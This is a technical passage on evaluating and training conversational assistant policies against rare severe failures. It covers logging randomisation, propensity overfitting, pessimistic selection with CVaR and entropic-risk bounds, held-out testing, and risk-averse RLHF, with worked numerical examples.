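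This policy had the highest combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using a tool. Their 95% intervals overlapped, at 0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198. The ranking also depended on how the score combined ratings, tool success and engagement. Always using a tool did worst of the four candidates on a simpler score that left out the ratings and did not adjust for users' health literacy.

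Always using a tool, rather than never using one, lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but raised it by 0.5 for those with high literacy and low confidence. With seven students in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so these figures are a reason to check such groups in a larger study, but they are not evidence about similar people. Even with only eight possible actions and few large weights, 280 ratings were too few for firm conclusions about averages, let alone rare harm.

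### Planning the randomisation for the next log

A developer can prepare for future questions by giving each option a minimum probability. If answering a question requires $m$ records of an option in a certain kind of conversation, and the developer expects $n$ such conversations, the minimum probability is $m/n$.

The choice of which conversations to randomize affects what the developer can learn from the log. In the filter example, the system handed over 20,000 conversations at random, but only 1,000 of them were flagged. If all 20,000 handovers had been in flagged conversations, the propensity there would have been 40% and the largest weight 2.5. With no failures among them, the upper limit on failures after handover would have been 7.5 per million instead of 150, for the same number of handovers. But the developer could then no longer use the log to estimate what happens when the assistant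 hands over unflagged conversations.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that choosing every action with equal probability minimises the worst possible error when the developer doesn't know which policies or outcomes to expect. With many actions, however, this can waste most of the data. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on ten promising actions were as informative as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly. The candidate policy being evaluated also used only ten actions, those with the highest true success rates.

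The paper also derives the best probabilities for a known candidate. Let $r(x,a)$ be the chance of the outcome that the developer wants to measure. For plain weighting, the probability of each option should be proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{r(x,a)}.$$

If the developer has several candidates, they replace $\pi(a \mid x)$ with the square root of the candidates' average squared probability. The paper is about recommendations, where the outcome is a success such as a user playing a song. The best logging policy therefore also produces more successes than the candidate does.

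When the outcome is a severe failure, following the same formula increases harm. Suppose a candidate policy would use direct and cautious answers equally often, and direct answers fail four times as often. The formula then assigns a probability of two thirds to direct answers and one third to cautious ones. The candidate would cause 62.5 severe failures per million conversations, while collecting the log that measures it most precisely would cause 75.

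Keeping a risky option at a minimum probability causes extra failures, and their number is easy to estimate. Suppose the company makes caution the default but still answers directly in 2% of conversations so that it can measure the failure rate of direct answers. In one million conversations, the 20,000 direct answers would cause about two severe failures, compared with 0.5 if they had been cautious. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value takes 25 failures, and caution would have prevented about 19 of them. Safer options have other drawbacks, such as staff time, since 20,000 handovers at ten minutes each take more than 3,300 hours.

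The risk of an untested option is harder to predict. If it fails severely in 1 in 1,000 conversations, using it 20,000 times would cause about 20 severe failures. The developer can limit the number of failures by choosing the option with a much lower probability at first and raising that probability in steps, as long as each record includes the propensity that applied at the time. If a safety rule sometimes overrides the random choice, the recorded propensity must account for that rule.

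Some replies are unacceptable to assign at random, even with a small probability. Medical researchers normally randomise treatments only when experts are uncertain which is better, and the same standard would rule out giving people in crisis a reply that the company already believes is more dangerous. Prinster and colleagues also note that collecting data from an unsafe policy may be unacceptable where the consequences are serious. The company can still randomise among options it considers safe enough for those users, such as two wordings of a referral to a helpline.

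## Selecting a policy without being misled by thin data

Even if the log covers every candidate policy, a developer who picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance. This problem gets worse with more candidates and fewer records for each.

Suppose a system adds one of 50 instructions to each conversation at random, and each instruction leads to severe failures in 1 in 10,000 conversations. In a log of one million conversations, each instruction has about 20,000 records and two expected failures. The chance that an instruction shows no failures is about 13.5%, so about seven of the 50 will show none. A developer who picks the instruction with the fewest logged failures will almost certainly pick one of these and estimate its failure rate at zero.

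A better instruction is also hard to find in such a log. If one instruction cut the rate to 1 in 40,000, it would have a 61% chance of showing no failures, but it would usually tie with six or seven others. A developer who broke the tie at random would pick it only about 9% of the time.

### Policies that avoid the evidence

Automated training makes the problem worse because it can search a huge number of policies. For example, it could find a policy that picks a different mode from the recorded one in every logged conversation. All the policy's weights would be zero, so its estimated severity would be zero, even though it could do anything in conversations outside the log, including answering directly every time.

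Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting. They show that its direction depends on the sign of the outcomes. If outcomes are zero or positive and lower is better, as with severity, the lowest estimate goes to policies that avoid the logged actions. Subtracting a constant from every outcome should not change which policy is best, but if it makes them all negative, the lowest estimate goes to policies that repeat the logged actions as often as possible. In one of their examples, with $k$ equally likely actions, such a policy gets an estimated loss of $-k$ or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2.

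They also tested this on four datasets in which a model assigns several labels to each item. On TMC, which has 22 labels, the logging policy got an average of 3.4 labels wrong per item. With positive losses, a standard learning method found a policy that got 17.3 wrong, which is worse than random guessing. That policy's average weight was 0.000 to three decimal places. When the losses were negative, the same method found a policy that got 2.2 labels wrong.

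### What self-normalisation cures

Swaminathan and Joachims' remedy is self-normalisation, which divides the weighted sum of severities by the sum of the weights. A policy can no longer lower its estimate just by making all its weights small, because the divisor shrinks too. Adding a constant to every severity adds the same constant to the estimate. On TMC, the self-normalised method got about 2.1 labels wrong with either scale, and its average weight stayed near 0.94.

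This fix is only partial, because a policy can still score well by avoiding just the logged failures. The three-mode log has 90 severe failures among 900,000 direct answers. A policy that answers directly except in the exact 90 contexts where a direct answer failed has an average weight of 0.9999 and a self-normalised failure rate of zero, but in new conversations it fails as often as "always direct". A developer who reads the 90 failures and writes an instruction to fit them could make a milder version of the same error.

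Self-normalisation also hides missing coverage. If a policy uses a new mode for medical questions and answers everything else directly, its estimate reflects only the non-medical conversations. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related problem with continuous actions. If the logging policy used only a limited range of actions, a learning algorithm can raise the self-normalised reward by moving probability outside that range, where there are no data.

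A different correction subtracts a baseline $\beta$ from each outcome before weighting, then adds it back:

$$\hat S_\beta(\pi) = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(s_i - \beta).$$

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, in large logs, self-normalisation behaves like this estimate with $\beta$ set to the policy's true average. The best baseline, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, ws)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$, usually gives a lower variance. It gives no improvement for "always cautious", because it equals the true average whenever a policy always picks one mode and that mode's propensity is the same in every context. Neither correction adds information about failures that are missing from a thin log.

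### Choosing the lowest upper limit

Pessimistic selection replaces each estimate with an upper confidence limit and picks the policy with the lowest limit. Suppose the three-mode log contains exactly the expected number of failures, with none among the handovers. The limits below hold for all three modes at once with 95% confidence.

| Policy | Records | Severe failures | Estimated rate | Upper limit |
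|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 900,000 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Always cautious | 80,000 | 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Always hand over | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 4,900 |

The lowest estimate belongs to handover, which has the fewest records, and the lowest upper limit to caution.

The guarantee behind this rule has a short proof. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be a policy's true risk, $\hat\rho(\pi)$ its estimate and $b(\pi)$ a limit on the error of that estimate. Suppose that all these limits hold at once. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the lowest $\hat\rho + b$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is truly best. Then

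$$\rho(\tilde\pi) \le \hat\rho(\tilde\pi) + b(\tilde\pi) \le \hat\rho(\pi^*) + b(\pi^*) \le \rho(\pi^*) + 2\,b(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ has the lowest upper limit. The loss from choosing $\tilde\pi$ instead of the best policy is therefore at most $2b(\pi^*)$, however poorly the log covers the other candidates. If the developer picks the lowest estimate instead, the loss can be as large as $b(\pi^*) + b(\tilde\pi)$, and the chosen policy may be the one the log covers worst.

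Pessimism improves the choice only when some candidates have better data than others. The 50 instructions all have about 20,000 records, so the candidates with the lowest estimated failure rates also have the lowest upper limits. The developer would still pick at random from the seven with no recorded failures, but would report an upper limit of about 1 in 2,900 instead of a failure rate of zero. That limit is looser than the 1 in 6,700 that the rule of three gives for a single candidate, because it has to hold for all 50 at once.

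### An algorithm for any Lipschitz risk measure

Wan and colleagues extend pessimistic selection from averages to every Lipschitz risk measure, including CVaR and entropic risk. Their candidates are deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in a given context. They write for rewards, so the steps below reverse the direction:

1. For each candidate $\pi$, find the logged contexts where the logging policy could have taken the candidate's action. Call these covered, and let $r_\pi$ be the share of contexts that are not.
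2. Estimate the share of conversations above each severity $t$. Covered records count with their usual weights. Each uncovered context counts as a conversation of the maximum severity $D$. If the total exceeds 1, reduce it to 1.
3. Calculate the risk measure $\hat\rho(\pi)$ from this distribution.
4. Add a penalty of $L\,R(\pi)$, where $L$ is the measure's Lipschitz constant and $R(\pi)$ limits the error in the distribution.
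5. Pick the candidate with the lowest total.

The error limit is

$$R(\pi) = r_\pi + (2 + \sigma_\pi)\sqrt{\frac{8C}{n}}, \qquad C = d\log(nK^2) + \log\frac{20}{\delta}, \qquad \sigma_\pi^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{covered}} \frac{1}{\mu(\pi(x_i) \mid x_i)^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $d$ is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. It is the largest number of contexts for which the set contains every combination of choices between two actions per context. A more flexible set can fit more chance patterns in the log, so it gets a larger penalty. The developer can calculate $\sigma_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ from the contexts and propensities before looking at any outcome.

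Filling coverage gaps with the worst outcome, as Wan and colleagues' rule does, makes it possible to compare policies with gaps of different sizes. A policy with a gap in 0.1% of contexts can still beat one with a gap in 5%. Earlier pessimistic methods for average rewards could not make this comparison because they gave an infinite penalty to any policy with a coverage gap.

The rule counts each gap twice, though. With a gap of 0.5%, the filled-in conversations alone raise CVaR at $q$ = 1% to at least 50 points out of 100, and the $r_\pi$ in the penalty adds another 50. For measures that never fall when outcomes get worse, such as CVaR, the upper limit would still be valid without $r_\pi$ in the penalty, because the first step already fills the gap with the worst possible outcomes.

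Wan and colleagues also offer a doubly robust version, in which a model predicts the outcomes in uncovered contexts. Its penalty includes the model's true error in those contexts, which nobody can calculate from the log. To get a usable limit, a developer has to assume something about that error, and the safe assumption is again the worst case.

### Does a tail measure need more data?

Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk measures have "no additional statistical cost" compared with average reward. This is true of the rate at which the error shrinks, but not of the Lipschitz constant that multiplies this rate. At $q$ = 1%, the constant is 100 times as large for CVaR as for the mean, so by this limit the developer would need 10,000 times as many records to reduce the penalty to the same number of points.

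Their sharper limit for a single fixed policy shows the size of the problem. It replaces $\sigma_\pi$ with a smaller quantity, which is $\sqrt{12.5}$ for "always cautious". With one million records and 95% confidence, the largest possible error in the distribution is

$$(\sqrt{12.5} + 1)\sqrt{\frac{8\log 160}{1{,}000{,}000}} + \frac{2\log 160}{3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.08} \approx 0.029.$$

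Multiplying by $D/q$ = 10,000 gives about 290 points on a 100-point scale. Reducing this to 10 points would take more than 800 million records. The formula for $R(\pi)$ above, which covers a set of policies at once, gives about 1,900 points even for a set with $d$ = 1.

The $1/q$ in Wan and colleagues' penalty is probably too pessimistic, because part of it comes from the method of proof rather than from CVaR itself. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) studied algorithms that choose their own actions as they learn. For single decisions, they proved that the unavoidable loss grows as $1/\sqrt{q}$ and gave an algorithm that achieves this rate. For sequences of decisions, their algorithm's guarantee grows as $1/\sqrt{q}$ under a continuity assumption and as $1/q$ otherwise. Learning from a fixed log is a different problem, but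 the standard error of a CVaR estimate also grows as $1/\sqrt{q}$. With a $1/\sqrt{q}$ penalty, CVaR at 1% would need about 100 times as many records as the mean.

Wan and colleagues also argue that no method could improve on theirs by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They first prove a lower bound on the distance between the outcome distributions of the best policy and the chosen one. To turn this into a lower bound on risk, they state that the best policy under a monotone measure must be at least as good as the others at every outcome level.

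Monotonicity means that a policy that is better at every level has lower risk, but a policy can have lower risk without being better at every level. In the earlier example, policy P caused harm of severity 10 in 1% of conversations, and policy Q caused harm of severity 100 in 0.1%. P has the lower CVaR at $q$ = 0.1%, yet it causes harm ten times as often as Q.

The statement holds in the special cases that Wan and colleagues construct for their proof, where every outcome is either good or bad. But in those cases, both actions that the algorithm has to tell apart have bad outcomes between a quarter and three quarters of the time. At $q$ = 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes are then all bad whichever action the policy takes, so both actions have the maximum CVaR and choosing the wrong one does not make CVaR worse. The argument therefore gives no lower limit for CVaR in small tails. The upper limit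 on the loss from pessimistic selection has a separate proof and is unaffected.

### Other penalties on the same log

In an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), Swaminathan and Joachims proposed penalising policies whose estimates vary a lot. The developer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}, \qquad u_i = s_i\min(w_i, M),$$

where $M$ caps the weights and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty still helps after self-normalisation. On TMC, the self-normalised method got 3.6 labels wrong without it and 2.1 with it.

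For rare failures on a severity scale, however, the penalty can vanish when the data are thinnest. The 20,000 handovers without a failure have an estimated variance of zero, so handover gets no penalty. The theorem that motivates the method has another term, proportional to the cap $M$, which would stay above zero, but the developer minimises a quantity that omits this term.

Logarithmic smoothing reduces large weights gradually. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use costs between −1 and 0, where −1 is best. Severity fits this scale if $c = s/D - 1$. Their estimate is

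$$\hat R_\lambda(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda}\log(1 - \lambda w_i c_i), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

On this scale, each harmless record counts as evidence in a policy's favour. Smoothing reduces the largest pieces of such evidence, so policies that rely on a few heavily weighted records look worse. The upper limit on a policy's true cost is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 - \exp\left[-\lambda\left(\hat R_\lambda(\pi) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}\right)\right]\right).$$

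Everything in the upper limit except $\hat R_\lambda(\pi)$ is the same for all candidates, so the candidate with the lowest smoothed estimate also has the lowest upper limit. As in the short proof above, the guaranteed loss depends on how well the log covers the best policy. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Sakhi and colleagues tested this on 11 classification datasets with ten random seeds each. In each of the 110 cases, the methods chose among a faulty logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. The plain and self-normalised estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic methods never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation. The tests measured average loss on tasks where bad outcomes were common.

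The result is different for rare failures. The table applies each method to the three-mode log, assuming that severe failures have severity 100 and nothing else does harm. It shows 95% confidence limits on CVaR at $q$ = 1%, each for one policy at a time. We use $\lambda$ = 0.001, or $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in Sakhi and colleagues' experiments. The formulas can give figures above 100, although the true CVaR cannot exceed 100.

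| Method | Direct | Cautious | Handover | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | Handover |
| Variance penalty, 1.645 standard errors | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Handover |
| Upper limit from the number of failures | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Cautious |
| Upper limit from logarithmic smoothing | 32 | 87 | 267 | Direct |
| Wan and colleagues' estimate and fixed-policy limit | 132 | 290 | 516 | Direct |

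The last two methods choose direct answers, which fail four times as often as cautious ones. The penalties in these methods depend mostly on the size of the weights and are far larger than the differences in risk, so the methods favour whatever the logging policy did most often.

For logarithmic smoothing, the cause is the change of scale to costs between −1 and 0. On that scale, the estimated failure rate is 1 minus the weighted share of harmless conversations. For the cautious mode, smoothing lowers that share by about 0.6 percentage points and so raises the estimated failure rate by the same amount, which is far larger than the true rate of 0.0025%.

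The limit based on counting failures works better because it uses the fact that failures are rare. It applies here because the propensities are the same in every context. The proof of pessimistic selection holds for any valid upper limits, so a developer with a few randomly assigned modes should use limits based on failure counts rather than a general formula.

### Penalties for an unlimited number of policies

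When training adjusts a policy's parameters continuously, there is no finite list of candidates to correct for. PAC-Bayesian bounds handle this by treating a policy as a probability distribution $Q$ over simple decision rules. The developer fixes a reference distribution $P$ in advance, usually one that reproduces the logging policy. In Sakhi and colleagues' version, the quantity to minimise is

$$\hat R^{\mathrm{lin}}_\lambda(\pi_Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}{\lambda n}, \qquad \hat R^{\mathrm{lin}}_\lambda(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\lambda}\log\left(1 - \frac{\lambda c_i}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\right).$$

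The KL divergence here compares distributions over decision rules, not over replies as in the earlier section on text. The penalty is small for a policy that stays near the reference and grows as the policy fits more details of the log. The resulting limit holds for every $Q$ at once, so the developer can trust it however they search for a policy.

On average across 200 test cases, minimising this bound guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement over the logging policy, and the learned policies achieved 37%. The penalty is again too large for rare failures. With one million records and $\lambda$ = 0.001, a divergence of 10 nats adds 0.01 to the limit on the failure rate, or 100 points to CVaR at 1%.

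This bound also includes a penalty for keeping the old policy. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) notes that a variance-like term stays above zero even if the logging policy is already optimal. In Sakhi and colleagues' formula for the guaranteed loss, the corresponding term for an unchanged policy is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of actions when most outcomes are harmless. It matters little when choosing among three modes but a lot when choosing among 1,000 prompts.

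### When shrinking large weights hides harm

Shrinking weights makes a policy look worse if the records count towards a benefit but safer if they count towards severity, so it is cautious only in the first case.

The log-sum-exponential estimator is a clear example. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, designed it for rewards that contain extreme values or errors. Writing $z_i$ for a record's weight times its outcome, the estimate is

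$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\lambda z_i}\right), \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

This estimator uses the formula for entropic risk with a negative parameter, so the largest values count for less instead of more.

Behnamnia and colleagues tested this estimator on a distribution with rare, very large values and a true mean of 1. With 10,000 samples and $\lambda$ = −0.1, its variance was 0.027, compared with 0.84 for the plain average, and its typical error was also much smaller. But its estimates were 0.16 too low on average, and this bias did not shrink as the sample grew from 10 to 10,000. Estimates that are too low are cautious when the values are rewards, but when the values measure severity, they leave out some of the harm from the worst cases.

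The earlier example of a new kind of dangerous advice shows how much harm can go uncounted. The old model gave this advice once in a billion conversations and the new model once in 5,000, so a single logged case has a weight of 200,000. The table scores that case as 1 and treats giving the advice as a single action.

| Method, applied directly to severity | Formula for the weighted failure | What the one case counts for |
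|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | $\pi/\mu$ | 200,000 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.001 | $\log(1 + \lambda\pi/\mu)/\lambda$ | 5,300 |
| Clipping at 100 | $\min(\pi/\mu, 100)$ | 100 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | depends on all records | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | $\pi/\mu^{\alpha}$ | 6.3 |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.001 | $\pi/(\mu + \gamma)$ | 0.2 |

In a log of one million conversations, even clipping the weights at 100 can lower the estimated failure rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. The unclipped estimate is far too high, but it would at least prompt the developer to read the conversation that produced it.

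Sakhi and colleagues avoid this error by requiring negative costs, but this leads to the loose limits described above. A developer who uses a severity scale and shrinks the weights should compare the estimate with the unshrunk one and read every failure whose weight the method reduced.

### Testing the chosen policy once

A simpler protection is to keep some of the log out of the selection altogether. The order matters:

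1. Write down the candidates, the risk measure, the grader and the failure rate that a candidate has to beat.
2. Split the log into a selection part and a test part. Split it by user, so that no one's conversations fall into both.
3. Pick the candidate with the lowest upper limit on the selection part.
4. Calculate that candidate's upper limit on the test part, once.
5. Deploy it only if it passes, and otherwise keep the current policy.

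If someone drafted a candidate policy after reading logged failures, those users' conversations belong in the selection part of the data, because the candidate already fits them. Any cap on the weights must also be set before the test.

The test works because luck in the selection part doesn't help a candidate in the test part. An instruction that showed no failures during selection, but has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, will fail at that rate in the test part too. If the test has a 5% error rate, a single candidate that is no better than required has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 such candidates on the same test part, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 64%. A developer who revises a candidate after it fails the test therefore needs new records to test the revision.

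When failures are rare, the developer has to hold back a lot of data to test a policy. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that "always cautious" fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the policy's true failure rate is 1 in 40,000.

| Share of the log used for the test | Cautious records in the test | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 0 | 37% |
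| 80% | 64,000 | 2 | 78% |
| 100%, with a single candidate fixed in advance | 80,000 | 3 | 86% |

With an even split, the developer would reject this much safer policy most of the time. With only a few candidates, the developer should keep most of the log for the test, or choose the candidate on other grounds and use the whole log to test it. With 50 instructions, no split would work, because each instruction has only 20,000 records in total, and even 20,000 records without a failure would not show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

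Checks on the weights are useful before the test but can't replace it. A rule of thumb in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) is to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. The "always hand over" policy would pass at 2%, even though the log has too few handovers to show that they are safer than direct answers.

A candidate that fails the test isn't necessarily dangerous, and keeping the current policy can also do harm. If the assistant keeps answering directly when the cautious mode is four times safer, it causes about 75 avoidable severe failures per million conversations. The developer can collect better data instead of relaxing the test. If the next log covered one million conversations and the assistant used the cautious mode in half of them, the candidate would almost certainly pass a test on 80% of that log.

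## Training language models on their worst outputs

Choosing among existing policies only helps if one of them is good enough. A developer who can change the model can also train it on its worst replies. This is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its replies get higher scores from a reward model. A reward model is a second model trained, usually on people's choices between pairs of replies, to predict how good a reply is.

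Ordinary RLHF improves the average score. To reduce the tail instead, the developer repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the log.
2. Let the current model write a new reply to each prompt.
3. Score the replies with the reward model.
4. Keep the worst fraction $q$ and adjust the model so that it writes such replies less often.

The log supplies only the prompts, and the model in training generates the replies, so the developer doesn't need importance weights. But the severities come from the reward model, so training reduces the tail of its scores, which may differ from the tail of real harm.

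### The gradient of CVaR

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, and let $S$ be the severity that the reward model assigns to reply $y$ in context $x$. The minimisation formula gives CVaR as the lowest value of $z + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\max(S-z,\,0)]/q$ over all thresholds $z$.

Changing $\theta$ also moves the best threshold $z$. But at the minimum, a small change in $z$ has no first-order effect on the total, so the developer can treat $z$ as fixed. Then only the probabilities of the replies depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

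$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\max(S-z,\,0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction. Suppose a batch has ten replies, the three worst have severities of 60, 40 and 20, and $q$ is 20%. The threshold is 20, so the update penalises the worst reply with weight (60 − 20)/(0.2 × 10) = 20 and the next with weight 10. The other eight have weight zero.

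Only about a fraction $q$ of the replies therefore affects the update. In a batch of 128, that is about 13 replies at $q$ = 10% and one at $q$ = 1%. At $q$ = 0.1%, it is one reply in every eight batches.

Even with a small $q$, training on CVaR can teach the model the same thing as training on average severity. If a model fails severely in 1 in 10,000 replies and is harmless in the rest, its CVaR at 1% is 100 times its average severity, so training on CVaR is the same as training on the average with steps 100 times as large.

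### Why training starts with a large tail fraction

The gradient has no negative weights, so the update makes bad replies less likely but provides no information about which replies should replace them. If an untrained model nearly always continues a hostile prompt with hostile text, those continuations make up the whole tail. The few good continuations have weight zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

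Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, deal with this in two ways. They start from a model they have already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and they train on whole batches for the first 30 iterations before dropping the best replies at a steady rate. In their film-review task, the number of replies used per batch falls from 128 to 52 (40% of the batch). Only about the last ten of the 194 iterations use that few, so most of the training happens at a larger $q$.

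Risk-Averse RLHF also simplifies the gradient. It picks the worst replies but passes them to PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm that compares each reply's score with a predicted score and limits the size of each change to the model. As in ordinary RLHF, the method penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

### What Risk-Averse RLHF achieved

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Each continuation was at most 48 tokens. In the table, higher scores are better, and the margins are standard deviations over three training runs.

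| Test | Untuned model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews, worst prompts | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments, worst prompts | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-2, web text, worst prompts | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-2, web text, all prompts (one run) | 3.58 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, film reviews, worst prompts (one run) | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
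| GPT-J, film reviews, all prompts (one run) | −0.06 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The "worst prompts" are those with the worst scores before the model writes anything, such as the openings of very negative reviews. The table therefore shows the average reply to difficult prompts, not CVaR over the worst replies. A rare dreadful reply to an ordinary prompt would not appear in the tail rows.

The average scores rose too, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimises the average and Risk-Averse RLHF does not. One possible reason is that the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point. It became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.4 on film reviews, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Lowering $q$ from 40% to 20% raised the score on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. In these tests,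 $q$ may therefore have partly controlled how strongly the model was trained. A fairer comparison would let both methods move equally far from the starting model.

### One model with an adjustable tail fraction

A company may want more caution in a medical service than in a story-writing tool, but Risk-Averse RLHF would need a separate model for each $q$. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes $q$ as an input. A small network uses $q$ to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. For the smallest model they tested, this adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

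They use the gradient above instead of sorting a batch. A second small network predicts the threshold $z$ for each prompt and each $q$, and training raises the threshold whenever more than a fraction $q$ of replies exceed it. The tail is defined over replies to a single prompt, whereas Risk-Averse RLHF pools the replies to many prompts.

Liu and colleagues trained at $q$ = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested at values in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 replies and averaged the scores of the worst fraction $q$ of them. The harm scores below come from a model that rates how harmful a reply is, with the sign reversed so that higher scores mean safer replies. The film-review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

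| Training | Pythia-70M, harm: q = 20% / 80% | Pythia-70M, film reviews: q = 20% / 80% | Llama-3.1-8B, harm: q = 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −2.70 / −2.26 |
| None, but the prompt explains q | 0.98 / 1.63 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 1.10 / 1.76 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, q = 10% | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | 8.59 / 9.25 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, q = 90% | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | 5.68 / 8.86 |
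| Risk-Averse RLHF, separate model for each tested q | 8.58 / 9.21 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 8.63 / 9.42 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 8.68 / 9.44 |

The adjustable model does about as well as separate models. On the film reviews, training at $q$ = 90%, which is close to training on the average, left the worst 20% of replies with lower scores than the untuned model's, so the tail needs attention.

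On the harm task, however, the adjustable setting adds little. A fixed Pythia-70M model trained at $q$ = 10% scores within 0.06 of the adjustable one at every tested $q$, and the standard deviations are about 0.2. If one cautious model is best at every setting, the developer can deploy it. This would also remove the risk, which Liu and colleagues mention, that someone could select a large $q$ to make the assistant less cautious.

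The published figures are strangely regular. In the first four rows of the table and the rows for the fixed models trained at 30%, 50% and 70%, all 28 harm scores are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and between 0.11 and 0.13 higher for Llama. The film-review scores of the two Pythia models differ by exactly 0.01 throughout, and their toxicity scores by 0.005. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such constant gaps. It is also odd that an untuned Llama, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, scores only 0.13 better at $q$ = 20% than a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Someone should replicate these results before a developer relies on them as evidence that the method works on larger models.

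### Entropic risk and CVaR in preference games

A reward model gives each reply one score, which hides disagreement between people. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) instead use a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one reply to another. The language model plays a game against a copy of itself, and the reward for each reply is the predicted chance that people prefer it to the copy's replies. Earlier methods of this kind maximise the average chance. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with entropic risk or CVaR, so a reply that loses badly to some of the copy's replies scores lower than one that does fairly well against all of them.

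The gradient of entropic risk involves every reply, but not equally:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda S}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right]}.$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.1 on the 0 to 100 severity scale, one reply of severity 100 in a batch of 128 gets 99% of the weight if the rest have severity 0. Entropic risk therefore depends on very few replies, as CVaR does with a small $q$.

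Small batches also bias the estimate. For a model that fails with severity 100 in 0.1% of replies, the true entropic risk is 31, but estimates from batches of 128 average about 6 because most batches contain no failure. Horwitz and colleagues add a correction for this kind of bias. In a simulated game with batches of 15, it reduced the squared error about fiftyfold. But the correction relies on variation within each batch, so it can't help when every reply in the batch is harmless.

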